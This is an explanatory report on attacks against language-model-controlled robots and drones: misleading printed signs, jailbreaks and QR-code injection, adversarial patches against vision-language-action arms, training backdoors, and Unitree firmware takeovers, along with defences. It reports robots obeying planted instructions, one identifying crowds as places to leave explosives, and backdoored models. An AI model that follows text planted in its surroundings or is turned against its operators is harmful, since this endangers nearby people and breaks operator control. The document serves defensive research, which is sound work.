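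Some of the attack's apparent success on InternVL came from the model's ordinary mistakes. On new driving pictures, InternVL gave the attacker's preferred answer 33.1% of the time with no sign in view, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made such mistakes without the sign, so the sign caused almost all of its wrong answers. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is more vulnerable because it reads text better.

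Designing signs for many pictures at once was worthwhile, because a sign made for a single landing picture succeeded 84.4% of the time on that picture but only 48.4% on new ones. However, the whole set contains only a little over a hundred pictures, and those for the two drone tasks came from a simulator. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples from the driving task, which could help an attacker place a sign that English-speaking people nearby would be less likely to understand and report.

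The team ran the physical test with printed signs and a small robotic car with a front camera. Another car stood in its way, so the right answer was to stop. With GPT-4o, the share of "proceed" answers rose from 4.3% without a sign to 87.8% with a sign on the other car and 92.5% with one beside the route. With InternVL, it rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. The team scored the models' answers to photographs from the car's camera, so these figures count wrong commands, not collisions. One explanation from GPT-4o included a warning that the car could hit something, followed by the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

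The landing task also had a closed-loop test in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the debris-covered roof had a sign saying it was safe to land, the drone went there in 92% of runs. This is a better test than single pictures because the drone's view changed as it moved, but every run used the same flight path.

Some of these signs contain false claims rather than instructions. The sign in the simulator made a false claim about the roof, and in the tracking task the attacker labelled an ordinary car with the name of the police department. That label might mislead a human searcher too. A defence that made the model ignore every instruction in the scene could therefore still leave it vulnerable to false claims.

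### Plain notes and newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of CHAI on models released in 2026. Two studies from that year tested simpler signs on a wider range of models, all released in 2025 or earlier.

Samarakoon and colleagues wrote 20 short notes without optimising them. They printed each note, laid it on a table beside three coloured baskets and photographed the scene from above. Each model had to plan how a robot arm would put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. The notes produced the attacker's intended outcome in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never produced that outcome. The arm did not move in these trials. Each model's 1,800 trials came from only 180 combinations of picture and command, repeated ten times each, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,800 different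 combinations would.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as one marking a collection point, never worked. Notes made to look like messages from the system, an operator or a safety authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on how the user had phrased the task. Spelling out the sorting rule made both models easier to mislead. The notes' overall success rate on Gemini rose to 41.2%, partly because some notes were written to replace the rule and had nothing to replace when the user hadn't stated one.

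The models also wrote a short explanation of each plan, and 99.9% of successful attacks came with an explanation that mentioned the note. This allowed the team to split the success rate into two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mention}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{mention})$$

For GPT-4o, this is 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27, and for Qwen it is 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05. Qwen's figure is lower partly because it mentioned the notes somewhat less often, but mostly because it usually rejected those it mentioned.

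Two of the notes worked fairly well on all three models. The note that claimed to override the operator succeeded 80% of the time on average, and the one that forbade the correct basket succeeded 67% of the time. Patterns without words transfer between models much less easily. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) computed faint noise that changed the plans of one open model in over 94% of cases. The same kind of noise succeeded at most 14.2% of the time on another open model and 1.3% on GPT-4o. Written notes probably transfer better because every such model has learned the language they use, whereas a pattern exploits quirks of one network.

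Chang and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several smaller models. Some of their signs were misleading, and others were helpful, such as a warning that a microwave was out of order. Part of their test set concerned image editing, so the figures are only a rough guide to robots. Without any defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading signs in the main comparison and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. GPT-4o followed 8.0% of the misleading signs and 65.0% of the helpful ones. GPT-5 therefore gets a perfect score on attack success, the usual measure, which does not count the danger of a robot ignoring a warning about a broken microwave.

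### Requests made to the robot itself

An attacker can also speak or type to the robot. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model does what its developers trained it to refuse. The best-known early example for robots is RoboPAIR, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania introduced in 2024. Like CHAI's search for phrases, it uses one language model to propose a wording and revise it based on the target's answers.

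University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that RoboPAIR, a jailbreaking method, reached a 100% jailbreak rate on three systems within days. The researchers had full access to a self-driving model called Dolphins and partial access to a wheeled Jackal robot that used GPT-4o. They could only send requests to the third system, a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used GPT-3.5. These models are now old, so the figure is not an estimate for current robots.

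Later attacks used simpler methods. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes robots that refused an openly violent order but complied when a researcher presented it as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as places to leave an explosive.

A jailbreak of a Unitree humanoid went beyond controlling its movement. Chaos Computer Club's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the abstract of a conference talk, says a single sentence was enough to jailbreak the robot's language-model agent and then gain root access, or full control of its operating system. According to heise's *39C3*, the robot used a ChatGPT model to turn voice commands into actions, and the speakers got it to run system commands. The damage was so great because the developers let a program that takes requests from anyone within earshot run such commands. They should not have relied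 on refusal training to protect those commands.

In August 2026, a group called BT6 demonstrated a related attack on a Go2 at the Black Hat security conference in the United States. According to *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian security news site, BT6 used two of Google's robotics models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and reached them only through the robot's camera and microphone. The group did not need stolen passwords or altered firmware.

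In one experiment, people spoke near the robot, their words entered the model's context, and the robot behaved more aggressively. The team compared the robot's actions before, during and after the speech. In another experiment, the robot's camera picked up a QR code containing an instruction to run up to a person of a certain description and jump, and the robot's behaviour changed markedly. BT6 grouped the failures by their effect on control. The robot might move against its task or safety rules, follow the attacker's context instead of its operator's commands, or ignore and reinterpret later commands.

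Antipov gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Antipov also does not explain how BT6 connected the Google models to the robot, so it is unclear whether an unmodified Go2 would react the same way. The demonstration does show that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2024. BT6 also found ordinary software flaws in the Go2, which do not depend on its language model.

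Attackers can combine signs with jailbreaks. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes black-box jailbreaks written on surfaces around the robot, so the attacker never has to address it directly. Space is a practical limit, because a long jailbreak may not fit on a wall.

### Why refusals made for chat fit robots badly

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful text, such as instructions for making a bomb. In *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, Robey contrasts attacks that produce such text with attacks on robots, which cause physical harm.

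The harm a robot's movement can do depends on its surroundings, whereas the harm in a text depends mostly on the text itself. The command "Move forward two metres" is safe in an empty corridor but dangerous at the top of a staircase. A model trained to recognise dangerous requests is unlikely to refuse it, because the wording is harmless. To detect the danger, the model would have to locate the stairs and predict what the movement would do.

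The film-script result has a similar explanation. Developers generally want chatbots to be able to write violent fiction. But a robot's controller executes the plan the model writes even if the request called it fiction, so an exception for fiction that is reasonable in chat becomes a way around the robot's rules.

Unlike a chatbot, a robot can also create a physical hazard by refusing a command. A drone that stops following commands is still in the air, and a robot arm that freezes may be holding a pan of hot oil. An attacker who only wants to interrupt the robot could shout a plausible safety warning and rely on the model's caution to stop it. Training the robot to stop more readily would make this attack easier.

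Most of CHAI's signs give the model nothing to refuse, because they steer it toward a choice it is already allowed to make. For example, the landing drone is supposed to choose a roof, and it may choose either one.

### Separating what a robot reads from what it obeys

The simplest defence is an extra line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues tested this and two alternatives on their 20 notes. In one, software found text in the image and painted over it before the model received the image. In the other, the same model received the image, the original command and its own plan in a separate query, and judged whether the plan followed the command.

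| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Separate query to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text painted over | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The extra instruction nearly eliminated successful attacks on Gemini, but two notes still worked every time on GPT-4o when the user had spelled out the sorting rule. One note falsely claimed that the correct basket was disabled. An instruction to ignore orders may not have stopped it because it was a claim rather than an order. This can't be the whole explanation, since the other note was a plain prohibition.

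Painting over the text stopped every attack, but the conditions were easy because the notes were printed and always lay in the same place. Software that looks for lettering might miss handwriting or a QR code like the one at Black Hat. Even if it found everything, painting over the text would leave the robot unable to read. None of the test tasks required reading, but Samarakoon and colleagues point out that a robot may need to read medicine labels, food packaging or warehouse shelves.

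Robots may come to depend on signs even more. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) proposes a standard set of signs for robots in eight categories, each with its own shape and colour. The signs would indicate, for example, whether a robot may handle an object or where it should charge. Anyone could print such a sign, so the standard would need a way to show who put it up.

Digitally signed machine-readable codes could help robots authenticate signs. A robot would accept only codes signed by the building's owner, and it would also have to check that each code is in the right place, because an attacker could photocopy a genuine one and hang it elsewhere. Burbano and colleagues note that authentication works only where the robot knows in advance whom to trust, as in a household. On a public street, a self-driving car has to respond to hand-held signs from road workers it has never encountered.

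Chang and colleagues tried to let the robot use signs without automatically obeying them. One model extracts any instructions from the scene. Another compares them with the user's request and decides whether to follow the user or give priority to a safety warning, and the planner works from that decision. With this design, none of the seven models followed more than 3.3% of misleading signs, and six of them followed at least 90% of helpful ones. GPT-5 followed 97.0% of helpful signs, up from 3.7%, and still followed no misleading ones.

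Both parts were necessary. When the team added only the model that extracts instructions, Gemini followed 36.0% of misleading signs, up from 5.5%, probably because extracting the instructions separately made them more prominent. With only the judging model, Gemini and Claude followed almost no helpful signs. Even with both models, the robot has no evidence about whether a sign is true. A false notice that the microwave is broken looks exactly like a genuine one, so an attacker who posts a plausible false sign can at least keep the robot from doing its job.

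### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A checker can also examine the resulting plan, regardless of where the instruction came from. The separate query in the sorting test, a basic version of this check, reduced GPT-4o's failures from 27.0% to 4.1%, so it missed about 15% of them. Its weakness is that the same model does the checking and receives the same note. For GPT-4o and Gemini, most of the remaining failures came from notes that claimed some kind of authority, so the same note could apparently mislead the model during both planning and checking.

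RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the checker further from the attacker. It starts from general safety rules that people wrote in advance, such as a rule against harming anyone. A trusted language model applies these rules to the robot's current surroundings and turns them into precise constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. For a robot near a blocked exit, one constraint might be

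$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{enter}(\text{exit zone})$$

which means that at every step of the plan, the robot is not entering the exit zone. A conventional algorithm then compares the plan with the constraints and changes it where they conflict, while keeping as much of the user's request as it can.

In tests with jailbreaks, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without making it worse at safe tasks. This approach is better suited to preventing physical harm than refusal training is, because it checks what the robot is about to do and where. But the tests did not include misleading signs. If a false sign causes the robot to record a crowded roof as clear, for example, RoboGuard's constraints will be wrong too.

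The general rules also have to cover the harm in question. A rule against hitting people would not stop a drone from following the wrong car, and a plan to follow the wrong car looks just like a plan to follow the right one.

Plan checking might also help against tampering during training. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) reports on a backdoor in a robot's planner that is activated by hidden trigger words. The researchers who studied the backdoor also built PROTEA, which is designed to detect unsafe plans before the robot acts on them.

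### Limits that the model can't change

The last barrier is a hand-coded safety layer between the model's command and the motors. It doesn't process text or spoken requests, so a sign or a film script can't change how it works. A landing drone could measure the roof with a depth sensor and block the descent if anything sticks up within 3 metres of the landing point. The debris in the simulator test would probably have triggered such a rule.

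A speed limit is cruder but does not depend on recognising anything. Kinetic energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so a 15-kilogram robot dog running into someone at 3 metres a second carries 67.5 joules. At half a metre a second it carries about 1.9 joules, a thirty-sixth as much. The robot could apply this limit whenever its sensors detect a person nearby and run faster otherwise.

Such a layer protects people only if the language model can't switch it off. According to Antipov, BT6 found a command on the Go2 that disables obstacle avoidance, and concluded that a combination of assigned roles could also turn off object detection. The firmware also contains a skill named "attack_people()". A safer design would give the model no command to disable the limits and would require a physical switch or a separately authenticated operator to disable them.

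None of the sign studies tested a hard-coded layer, so its benefit is only inferred from how the attacks work. It would also do little against attacks that break no physical rule, such as making a drone follow the wrong car at a safe height and speed, or making an arm gently put the wrong medicine on a tray. In these cases, the robot could ask a person to confirm its choice before acting, if the task allows for the delay.

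## Printed patches that misdirect robot arms

A language model that picks a landing site for a drone writes a command such as "left roof", which other software can check before the drone moves. A vision-language-action model skips the written command and directly outputs a robot arm's next small movement. Since 2024, researchers have shown that a pattern placed on the table can make such models fail at tasks they usually complete. Some patterns also make the arm stop or move in a direction the attacker chose.

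### From picture to movement

Most of this research attacks OpenVLA, a model that anyone can download. Suppose the instruction is to put a bottle in a pot. An image encoder divides the camera picture, which is 224 pixels on each side, into 256 small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers describing its content. A projector converts these lists into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model processes the squares and the instruction together, and an output stage turns the result into seven numbers. Three of them move the gripper, three rotate it and one opens or closes it. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write this as

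$$a = f_{\text{act}}\big(f_{\text{llm}}(f_{\text{prj}}(f_v(x)),\, c)\big)$$

where $x$ is the picture, $c$ the instruction and $a$ the movement. The functions are the encoder $f_v$, the projector $f_{\text{prj}}$, the language model $f_{\text{llm}}$ and the output stage $f_{\text{act}}$. The robot repeats this cycle up to several hundred times per task.

It is hard to tell a movement's purpose from the seven numbers that specify it. Moving the gripper forward by a centimetre may bring it closer to the bottle or to someone's hand. Software can reject a movement that is too fast or leaves the permitted area, but it can't check the movement against a plan because none is stated. Everything between the picture and the movement is long lists of numbers that people can't read.

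### One pattern in every frame

The attacker computes a single pattern $\delta$ and places it where the camera will capture it. Each picture then becomes

$$\tilde{x}_t = (1-M_t)\odot x_t + M_t\odot R_t(\delta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the original picture at step $t$, and $R_t(\delta)$ is the pattern as it appears from the camera. The mask $M_t$ is 1 for pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In many of the tests, the patch is 50 pixels wide and covers about 5% of the picture.

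An attacker who wants the task to fail looks for a pattern that pushes the movement as far as possible from the correct one. Taowen Wang and others took this approach in 2024 in an attack called UADA. An attacker who wants a particular movement $a^{*}$ looks for a pattern that brings the output close to it. If $\pi$ is the whole model, the two aims are

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi(\tilde{x},c) - a\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi(\tilde{x},c) - a^{*}\rVert^2$$

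with the average taken over many pictures and instructions. Making the task fail is easier, since almost any wrong movement will do. The closed loop also helps the attacker, because one wrong movement can lead to others.

There is some evidence about why a patch covering 5% of a picture can outweigh the rest. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined attention, the weights that determine how much each square of the picture influences the processing of each word. With their patch in view, most of the attention moved from the arm and the objects to the patch. Their patches also tended to resemble robot arms. The researchers suspect that the encoder has overfitted to arms, because one appears in every picture taken from the usual third-person camera.

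In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) found a similar effect inside the encoder. UADA made the encoder give the squares under the patch the features of a robot, as if a second arm were lying on the table. Another attack, VLA-Hijack, weakened the features of the real arm instead.

### What the attacker has to know

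Almost all the success rates in this research come from LIBERO, a simulator with 40 tabletop tasks in four groups. Besides OpenVLA, the attacks usually target OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved fine-tuning, and π0, a separately developed model.

Developers often download a public model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own robot. An attacker can download the same model and compute a patch on it, which may also work against the fine-tuned version. Xu and colleagues computed their patches using only a model's encoders. A patch computed with the fine-tuned encoders raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 74.7 percentage points, while one computed with the public base model's encoders raised it by 49.8 points. For π0, the increases were 31.4 and 9.3 points, respectively.

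Lu and colleagues designed a universal patch, one pattern for many tasks and models. Their program pushes the encoder's output away from its normal values and draws the model's attention to the patch. It also makes the patch's features resemble those of common words such as "put" and "left" and moves them away from those of the actual instruction. Before updating the patch, it weakens the patch's effect by adding faint noise to the picture, so that the final pattern doesn't depend on one model's quirks. The patch nearly disabled a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of tasks, but π0's success rate fell only from 92% to 86%.

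Attackers are also limited by how much of the task they can observe. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has access to the model's internals but sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run that may last hundreds. The attack places the patch where the instruction draws the most attention in the last available frame, then computes a pattern that shifts attention away from the named objects and bends the arm's path. The robot failed 81.0% of simulated runs when the attacker had 30 frames, and 58.7% when the attacker had 10. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, and the attacker would still have to print it. The attack is therefore more practical against a robot that repeats a task than against one that does it once.

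Most computed patches look like coloured noise, which someone might notice and remove. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made more natural-looking ones with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. Their program starts with an ordinary picture, adds some noise and lets the generator remove it. After each step, it adjusts the result:

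$$z_{t-1} = u_{t-1} - s\,g_t$$

where $u_{t-1}$ is the generator's partly cleaned picture in compressed form, $g_t$ is the direction that increases the error from the attacker's chosen movement, and $s$ sets the size of the adjustment. The program also keeps mixing in some of the original picture so that the result stays close to it.

With white-box access, the program calculates $g_t$ directly. A black-box attacker has to estimate it from the model's movements, which takes 204,800 queries per patch at the default setting. That is feasible for someone who can run the same model, but not for a visitor to a warehouse. Han and colleagues judged the patches' appearance with six image-quality measures and did not ask people to rate it.

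They also measured how closely the arm followed the chosen movement, which failure rates don't show. In simulated runs without a patch, 25.0% of OpenVLA's steps happened to match the target. This rose to 82.0% with a white-box patch and 67.3% with a black-box one.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker could choose which object a robot would mishandle by sliding the same 25-centimetre patch under it. They computed the patch on FastWAM, a model from a newer family that also learns to predict how a scene will change. In six tasks with two movable objects, they moved the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. The robot then completed only 2% to 3% of 300 runs across five models. In 87% to 90% of the failures, it had handled the first object correctly.

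This fits the idea that the patch's placement determines which object is affected, but the test covers only one direction. The evidence would be more convincing if the robot could still handle the second object with the patch under the first, but the paper does not report this.

### Results in simulation

Any unusual object in a robot arm's workspace can cause errors, so a fair test compares the optimised patch with an unoptimised one. The results table gives average task success in LIBERO. The unoptimised patch was an ordinary picture in Han and colleagues' tests and random colours in the others.

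| Study and model attacked | What the attacker had | No patch | Uncomputed patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA | Its encoders | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | Its encoders | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, OpenVLA | Its internals, first 30 frames | Not given | Not given | 19.0% |
| Han and colleagues, OpenVLA | Its output movements | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
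| Lu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | A related model | 98.3% | Not given | 5.8% |
| Lu and colleagues, π0 | A separately developed model | 92.0% | Not given | 86.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | A separately developed model | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% to 50.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, π0 | A separately developed model | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% to 26.0% |

Some of these papers count every failed run as a successful attack, although OpenVLA fails about a quarter of the tasks without a patch. A patch that hasn't been optimised raises its failure rate by another 16 to 21 percentage points. Optimised patches raise it far more, so most of their effect comes from the optimisation.

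Results for π0 differ widely. Lu and colleagues' test suggests that a patch from an unrelated model hardly affects it. But when Liu and colleagues recomputed that patch on FastWAM and put it under the object to be moved, π0's success rate fell to 49%. Placement seems to account for much of the difference. With Liu and colleagues' own patches, π0 succeeded about 50% of the time when the patch was in the middle of the table, away from the objects, twice as often as when it was under the object.

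A second camera on the robot's wrist may help protect against patches. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have one and resisted Xu and colleagues' attack better than OpenVLA did, but the models also differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch, which an attacker could not do with a single printed sheet.

### Printed patches and real arms

The papers by Lu and colleagues and by Han and colleagues both contain columns of results labelled "physical" that come from tests in the simulator. The teams computed the patches for these tests on a model trained with recordings of real robots. Lu and colleagues' "physical" success rate of 40.3% for OpenVLA-OFT is one of these simulated results.

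The best evidence from a real arm comes from Wang, Han and colleagues. They printed an 18-centimetre patch, fixed it to a rigid support facing an overhead camera and let OpenVLA control an industrial arm. The robot put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 trials without the patch and 12% of 50 trials with it. Its success rate at moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 58% to 8%. These drops are far too large to be due to chance, but the team reports no trials with a printed patch whose pattern was not computed for the attack. If such a patch lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 20 percentage points, as in simulation, the computed pattern would still account for most of the drop.

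The other physical tests are demonstrations. Lu and colleagues tried their patch on three tasks, with three trials, and the arm failed every time. Han and colleagues tested a Franka laboratory arm as it put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they brought the printed patch into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they brought it back, which suggests that the patch was responsible. Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but they give no success rates in the main paper.

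Lu and colleagues suggest that real arms are harder to attack than simulated ones because real scenes contain more clutter, blur and distortion, and because the smoothing of the arm's path can partly compensate for a few wrong movements.

### Backdoors planted during training

A printed patch exploits a weakness that the model already has, whereas an attacker with access to the training data can create a new weakness. To plant a backdoor in a robot arm, the attacker could add recordings in which a trigger, such as a red mug, is in view and the arm drops whatever it is holding. All the other recordings show normal behaviour. The model learns both behaviours, so the arm works properly until a red mug comes into view.

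The attacker could also train the backdoor into a complete model and publish it for others to download. Fine-tuning that model on recordings without red mugs is unlikely to remove the response. If robots share training, the attacker could instead insert the backdoor through poisoned updates.

Xueyang Zhou and others demonstrated a backdoor in vision-language-action models in *BadVLA* (2025). They optimised the hidden behaviour and the normal behaviour as separate objectives, which makes it easier to add the hidden behaviour without damaging the normal one.

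Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one scene out of 10,000, a buyer who tests the robot in 1,000 scenes has about a 9.5% chance of encountering it ($1 - 0.9999^{1000}$). A plan checker such as PROTEA does not help when the model outputs only movements, because there is no plan to check.

### Defences and attackers who know about them

Simple image filters barely help against these patches. When Wang, Han and colleagues blurred or compressed each picture before it reached OpenVLA, the failure rate fell only from 81.0% to about 80%. Han and colleagues' patches made OpenVLA fail 90% of the time even with very strong compression.

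Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to give nearly the same output with and without a patch. The average failure rate fell from 100% to about 66% under their own attack, and from 97% to 78% under UADA. Without a patch, the failure rate rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the defence has little effect on normal use. But the robot still failed 91% of long tasks under their attack, so the defence is far from sufficient. The paper does not describe testing the retrained encoder against a new patch computed for it, which an attacker who knew of the defence would try.

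Other defences leave the model's weights unchanged. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for areas that draw unusually steady attention from the model, after allowing for the arm itself. It edits a suspicious area in several ways and keeps the edit that best frees the model's attention and makes its next movement more certain. Under the UADA attack, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9%. Across four attacks, the rate ranged from 38% to 55%.

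The main drawback is that each step takes about 549 milliseconds, so a 300-step task needs nearly three minutes for the decisions alone. The four attacks were existing ones, and an attacker who knew of RECLAIM might look for a pattern that draws less attention.

*Detect and Suppress* (2026) monitors the model's internal activity with a simple classifier. When the classifier detects an attack, the software suppresses an internal feature associated with the attack. This improved task success for two newer models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, under intermittent UADA attacks. But the gains for SmolVLA were modest, and the defense made it perform worse when there was no attack. The paper leaves unfamiliar attacks and physical robots to future work.

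A more direct idea is to restore a readable step. Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before the robot moves, and software can check whether the text mentions the right objects. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) measured such a check by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random attacked case a higher alarm score than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.996 when the attack replaced the object names in the text with others, but fell to 0.493 when the attacker also put the original names back in.

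Wang, Xu and Li use information that a printed pattern can't change. A robot measures its own joint angles, so software that knows the arm's shape and the camera's position can calculate which squares of the picture contain the arm. It compares these with the squares whose features look robot-like to the encoder. The size of the mismatch is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, d_k^2}$$

where $w_k$ is the share of robot-like evidence in square $k$, and $d_k$ is that square's distance from the nearest one that should contain the arm. If 80% of the evidence lies on the real arm and 20% on a patch ten squares away, $D = \sqrt{0.2 \times 10^2} \approx 4.5$ squares. When $D$ is too high, the software finds the squares most responsible and makes the encoder ignore them. In normal use, the cost comes mainly from false alarms, because the software leaves the picture alone when it detects no mismatch.

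The team tested attackers who knew of this defence. To evade the alarm, one attack preserved the robot's features and another tried to keep $D$ low. Both did less damage than the ordinary attacks. The team also reports that the defence worked on a real arm.

It needs a calibrated camera, and bumping the camera could cause false alarms. More fundamentally, it detects only attacks that disturb the model's perception of the robot, so a pattern that changed only how the model perceives the bottle might go undetected. The tests did not include Liu and colleagues' patch, which is placed under the object.

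### Tabletops, warehouses and homes

In these experiments, the robot usually stands at a table and the main camera is fixed and close to the patch, so the patch's size seems modest. If a camera with a 60-degree view is 80 centimetres from the table, its picture covers a width of 2 × 0.8 × tan 30° ≈ 0.92 metres. A patch 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture is then about 21 centimetres across, close to the printed 18-centimetre patch. On a wall 3 metres away, the patch would have to be about 77 centimetres across to look as large.

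Larger patches are considerably more disruptive. In simulation, Lu and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 79.8% with a patch covering 3% of the picture, 61.5% with one covering 5%, and 20.8% with one covering 10%.

A warehouse packing station resembles the laboratory in that the camera is often fixed, the arm repeats similar tasks and the lighting hardly changes. Parcels and returned goods come from strangers, who could print a pattern on a box. An attacker would still need access to the robot's model or a related one, and couldn't control which way up the box lands.

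A home robot drives around, so a patch may be in view only briefly or at a steep angle. The bread test suggests that a brief appearance might only cause a pause. An outsider also has fewer chances to place a patch in a home, although a delivery box or a poster could carry one. But if a manufacturer installs the same model in every robot it sells, one pattern might work in many homes.

Success rates are also a poor measure of danger, because an arm that stops in mid-air and an arm that swings into a person count as the same failure. The studies mostly measure whether the object reached its destination, not what the arm hit on the way.

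## Remote takeover and data collection in Unitree robots

An attacker with root access to a robot can send it movement commands directly, without using a printed pattern or a misleading sign, and can read whatever its cameras and microphones record. Between September 2025 and October 2026, researchers published several ways to gain this access to robots from Unitree, a company in Hangzhou that sells four-legged robots such as the Go2 and humanoids such as the G1. One team also examined what a G1 sends to outside servers when nobody has attacked it.

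Unitree gets this attention partly because its robots are cheap. Two researchers who found flaws in the Go2 split the cost of one and spent a week testing it in a private home. Few people could buy and test a robot sold only to armies or factories.

The attacker in these threat models wants to run their own software on the robot as root. They can buy the same kind of robot and study it at leisure. To attack someone else's robot, they must be within Bluetooth range, be on the same network, or be able to get a tampered program onto the owner's phone.

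### One key for every robot

During setup of a new Unitree robot, a phone sends it the name and password of the owner's Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed an attack on this setup step and named it UniPwn. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected.

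The first fault was a shared key. The robots encrypted the setup messages with AES, a sound and widely used cipher, but every robot had the same key built into its software. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could send valid messages to all of them. The strength of a key depends on how uncertain an attacker is about it, which its entropy measures:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the attacker assigns to the key being $k$. A random 128-bit key has an entropy of 128 bits. Once the attacker knows the key, one $p_k$ is 1 and the others are 0, so $H$ is 0. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) therefore puts the effective entropy of such keys at zero.

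The second fault was that the robot inserted the network name and password into a system command without checking them for embedded commands, so an attacker could supply text that the robot executed as root. Prompt injection has the same basic form, but programmers can reliably prevent the older fault, command injection, by passing the input to the system as pure data.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10. A CVE number identifies a publicly known flaw. The entry attributes the range of affected products to shared firmware, the software built into a device. When robots share code, one mistake can affect models of very different shapes. Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025) calls UniPwn one of the first public exploits to affect an entire robotic product line.

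Makris and Finisterre also warned that UniPwn could spread by itself, because an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over too. Whether such an infection grows depends on

$$R = n\,p$$

where $n$ is the number of uninfected robots that each infected one encounters before somebody cleans it, and $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The infection tends to grow if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below. The only Go2 on a street would rarely meet another, but in a laboratory or at a trade fair with ten robots in range, even a 20% success rate gives an $R$ of 2.

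The flaw remained usable on older firmware. When security researcher Olivier Laflamme began work on a Go2 in October 2025, he installed version 1.1.7 because UniPwn gave him access to it, which suggests that Unitree had closed this route in later versions. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported on a video by Benn Jordan that showed commands running on a robot dog through the Wi-Fi password, apparently using the same flaw.

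### Unchecked programs on the Go2

In February 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two more flaws, which Laflamme had found with a researcher called Ruikai. Both concern a feature that lets owners write small programs for the Go2.

The first, CVE-2026-27509, was a case of missing authentication. The programs inside the robot exchange messages through a system called DDS, in which one program publishes on a named topic and others subscribe to it. On firmware 1.1.7, other devices on the network could also publish messages, including ones that contained a program for the robot to run, and the robot didn't check who had sent them.

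The second flaw, CVE-2026-27510, was that the robot ran programs without verifying that nobody had altered them. Owners build these programs by joining blocks in a phone app, which stores the code on the phone and sends it to the robot. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.6 out of 10, although the attack requires some action by the user. The obvious risk is a program that an owner downloads from a stranger. When Unitree fixed the flaw, it also introduced stricter review of uploads to its marketplace for such programs.

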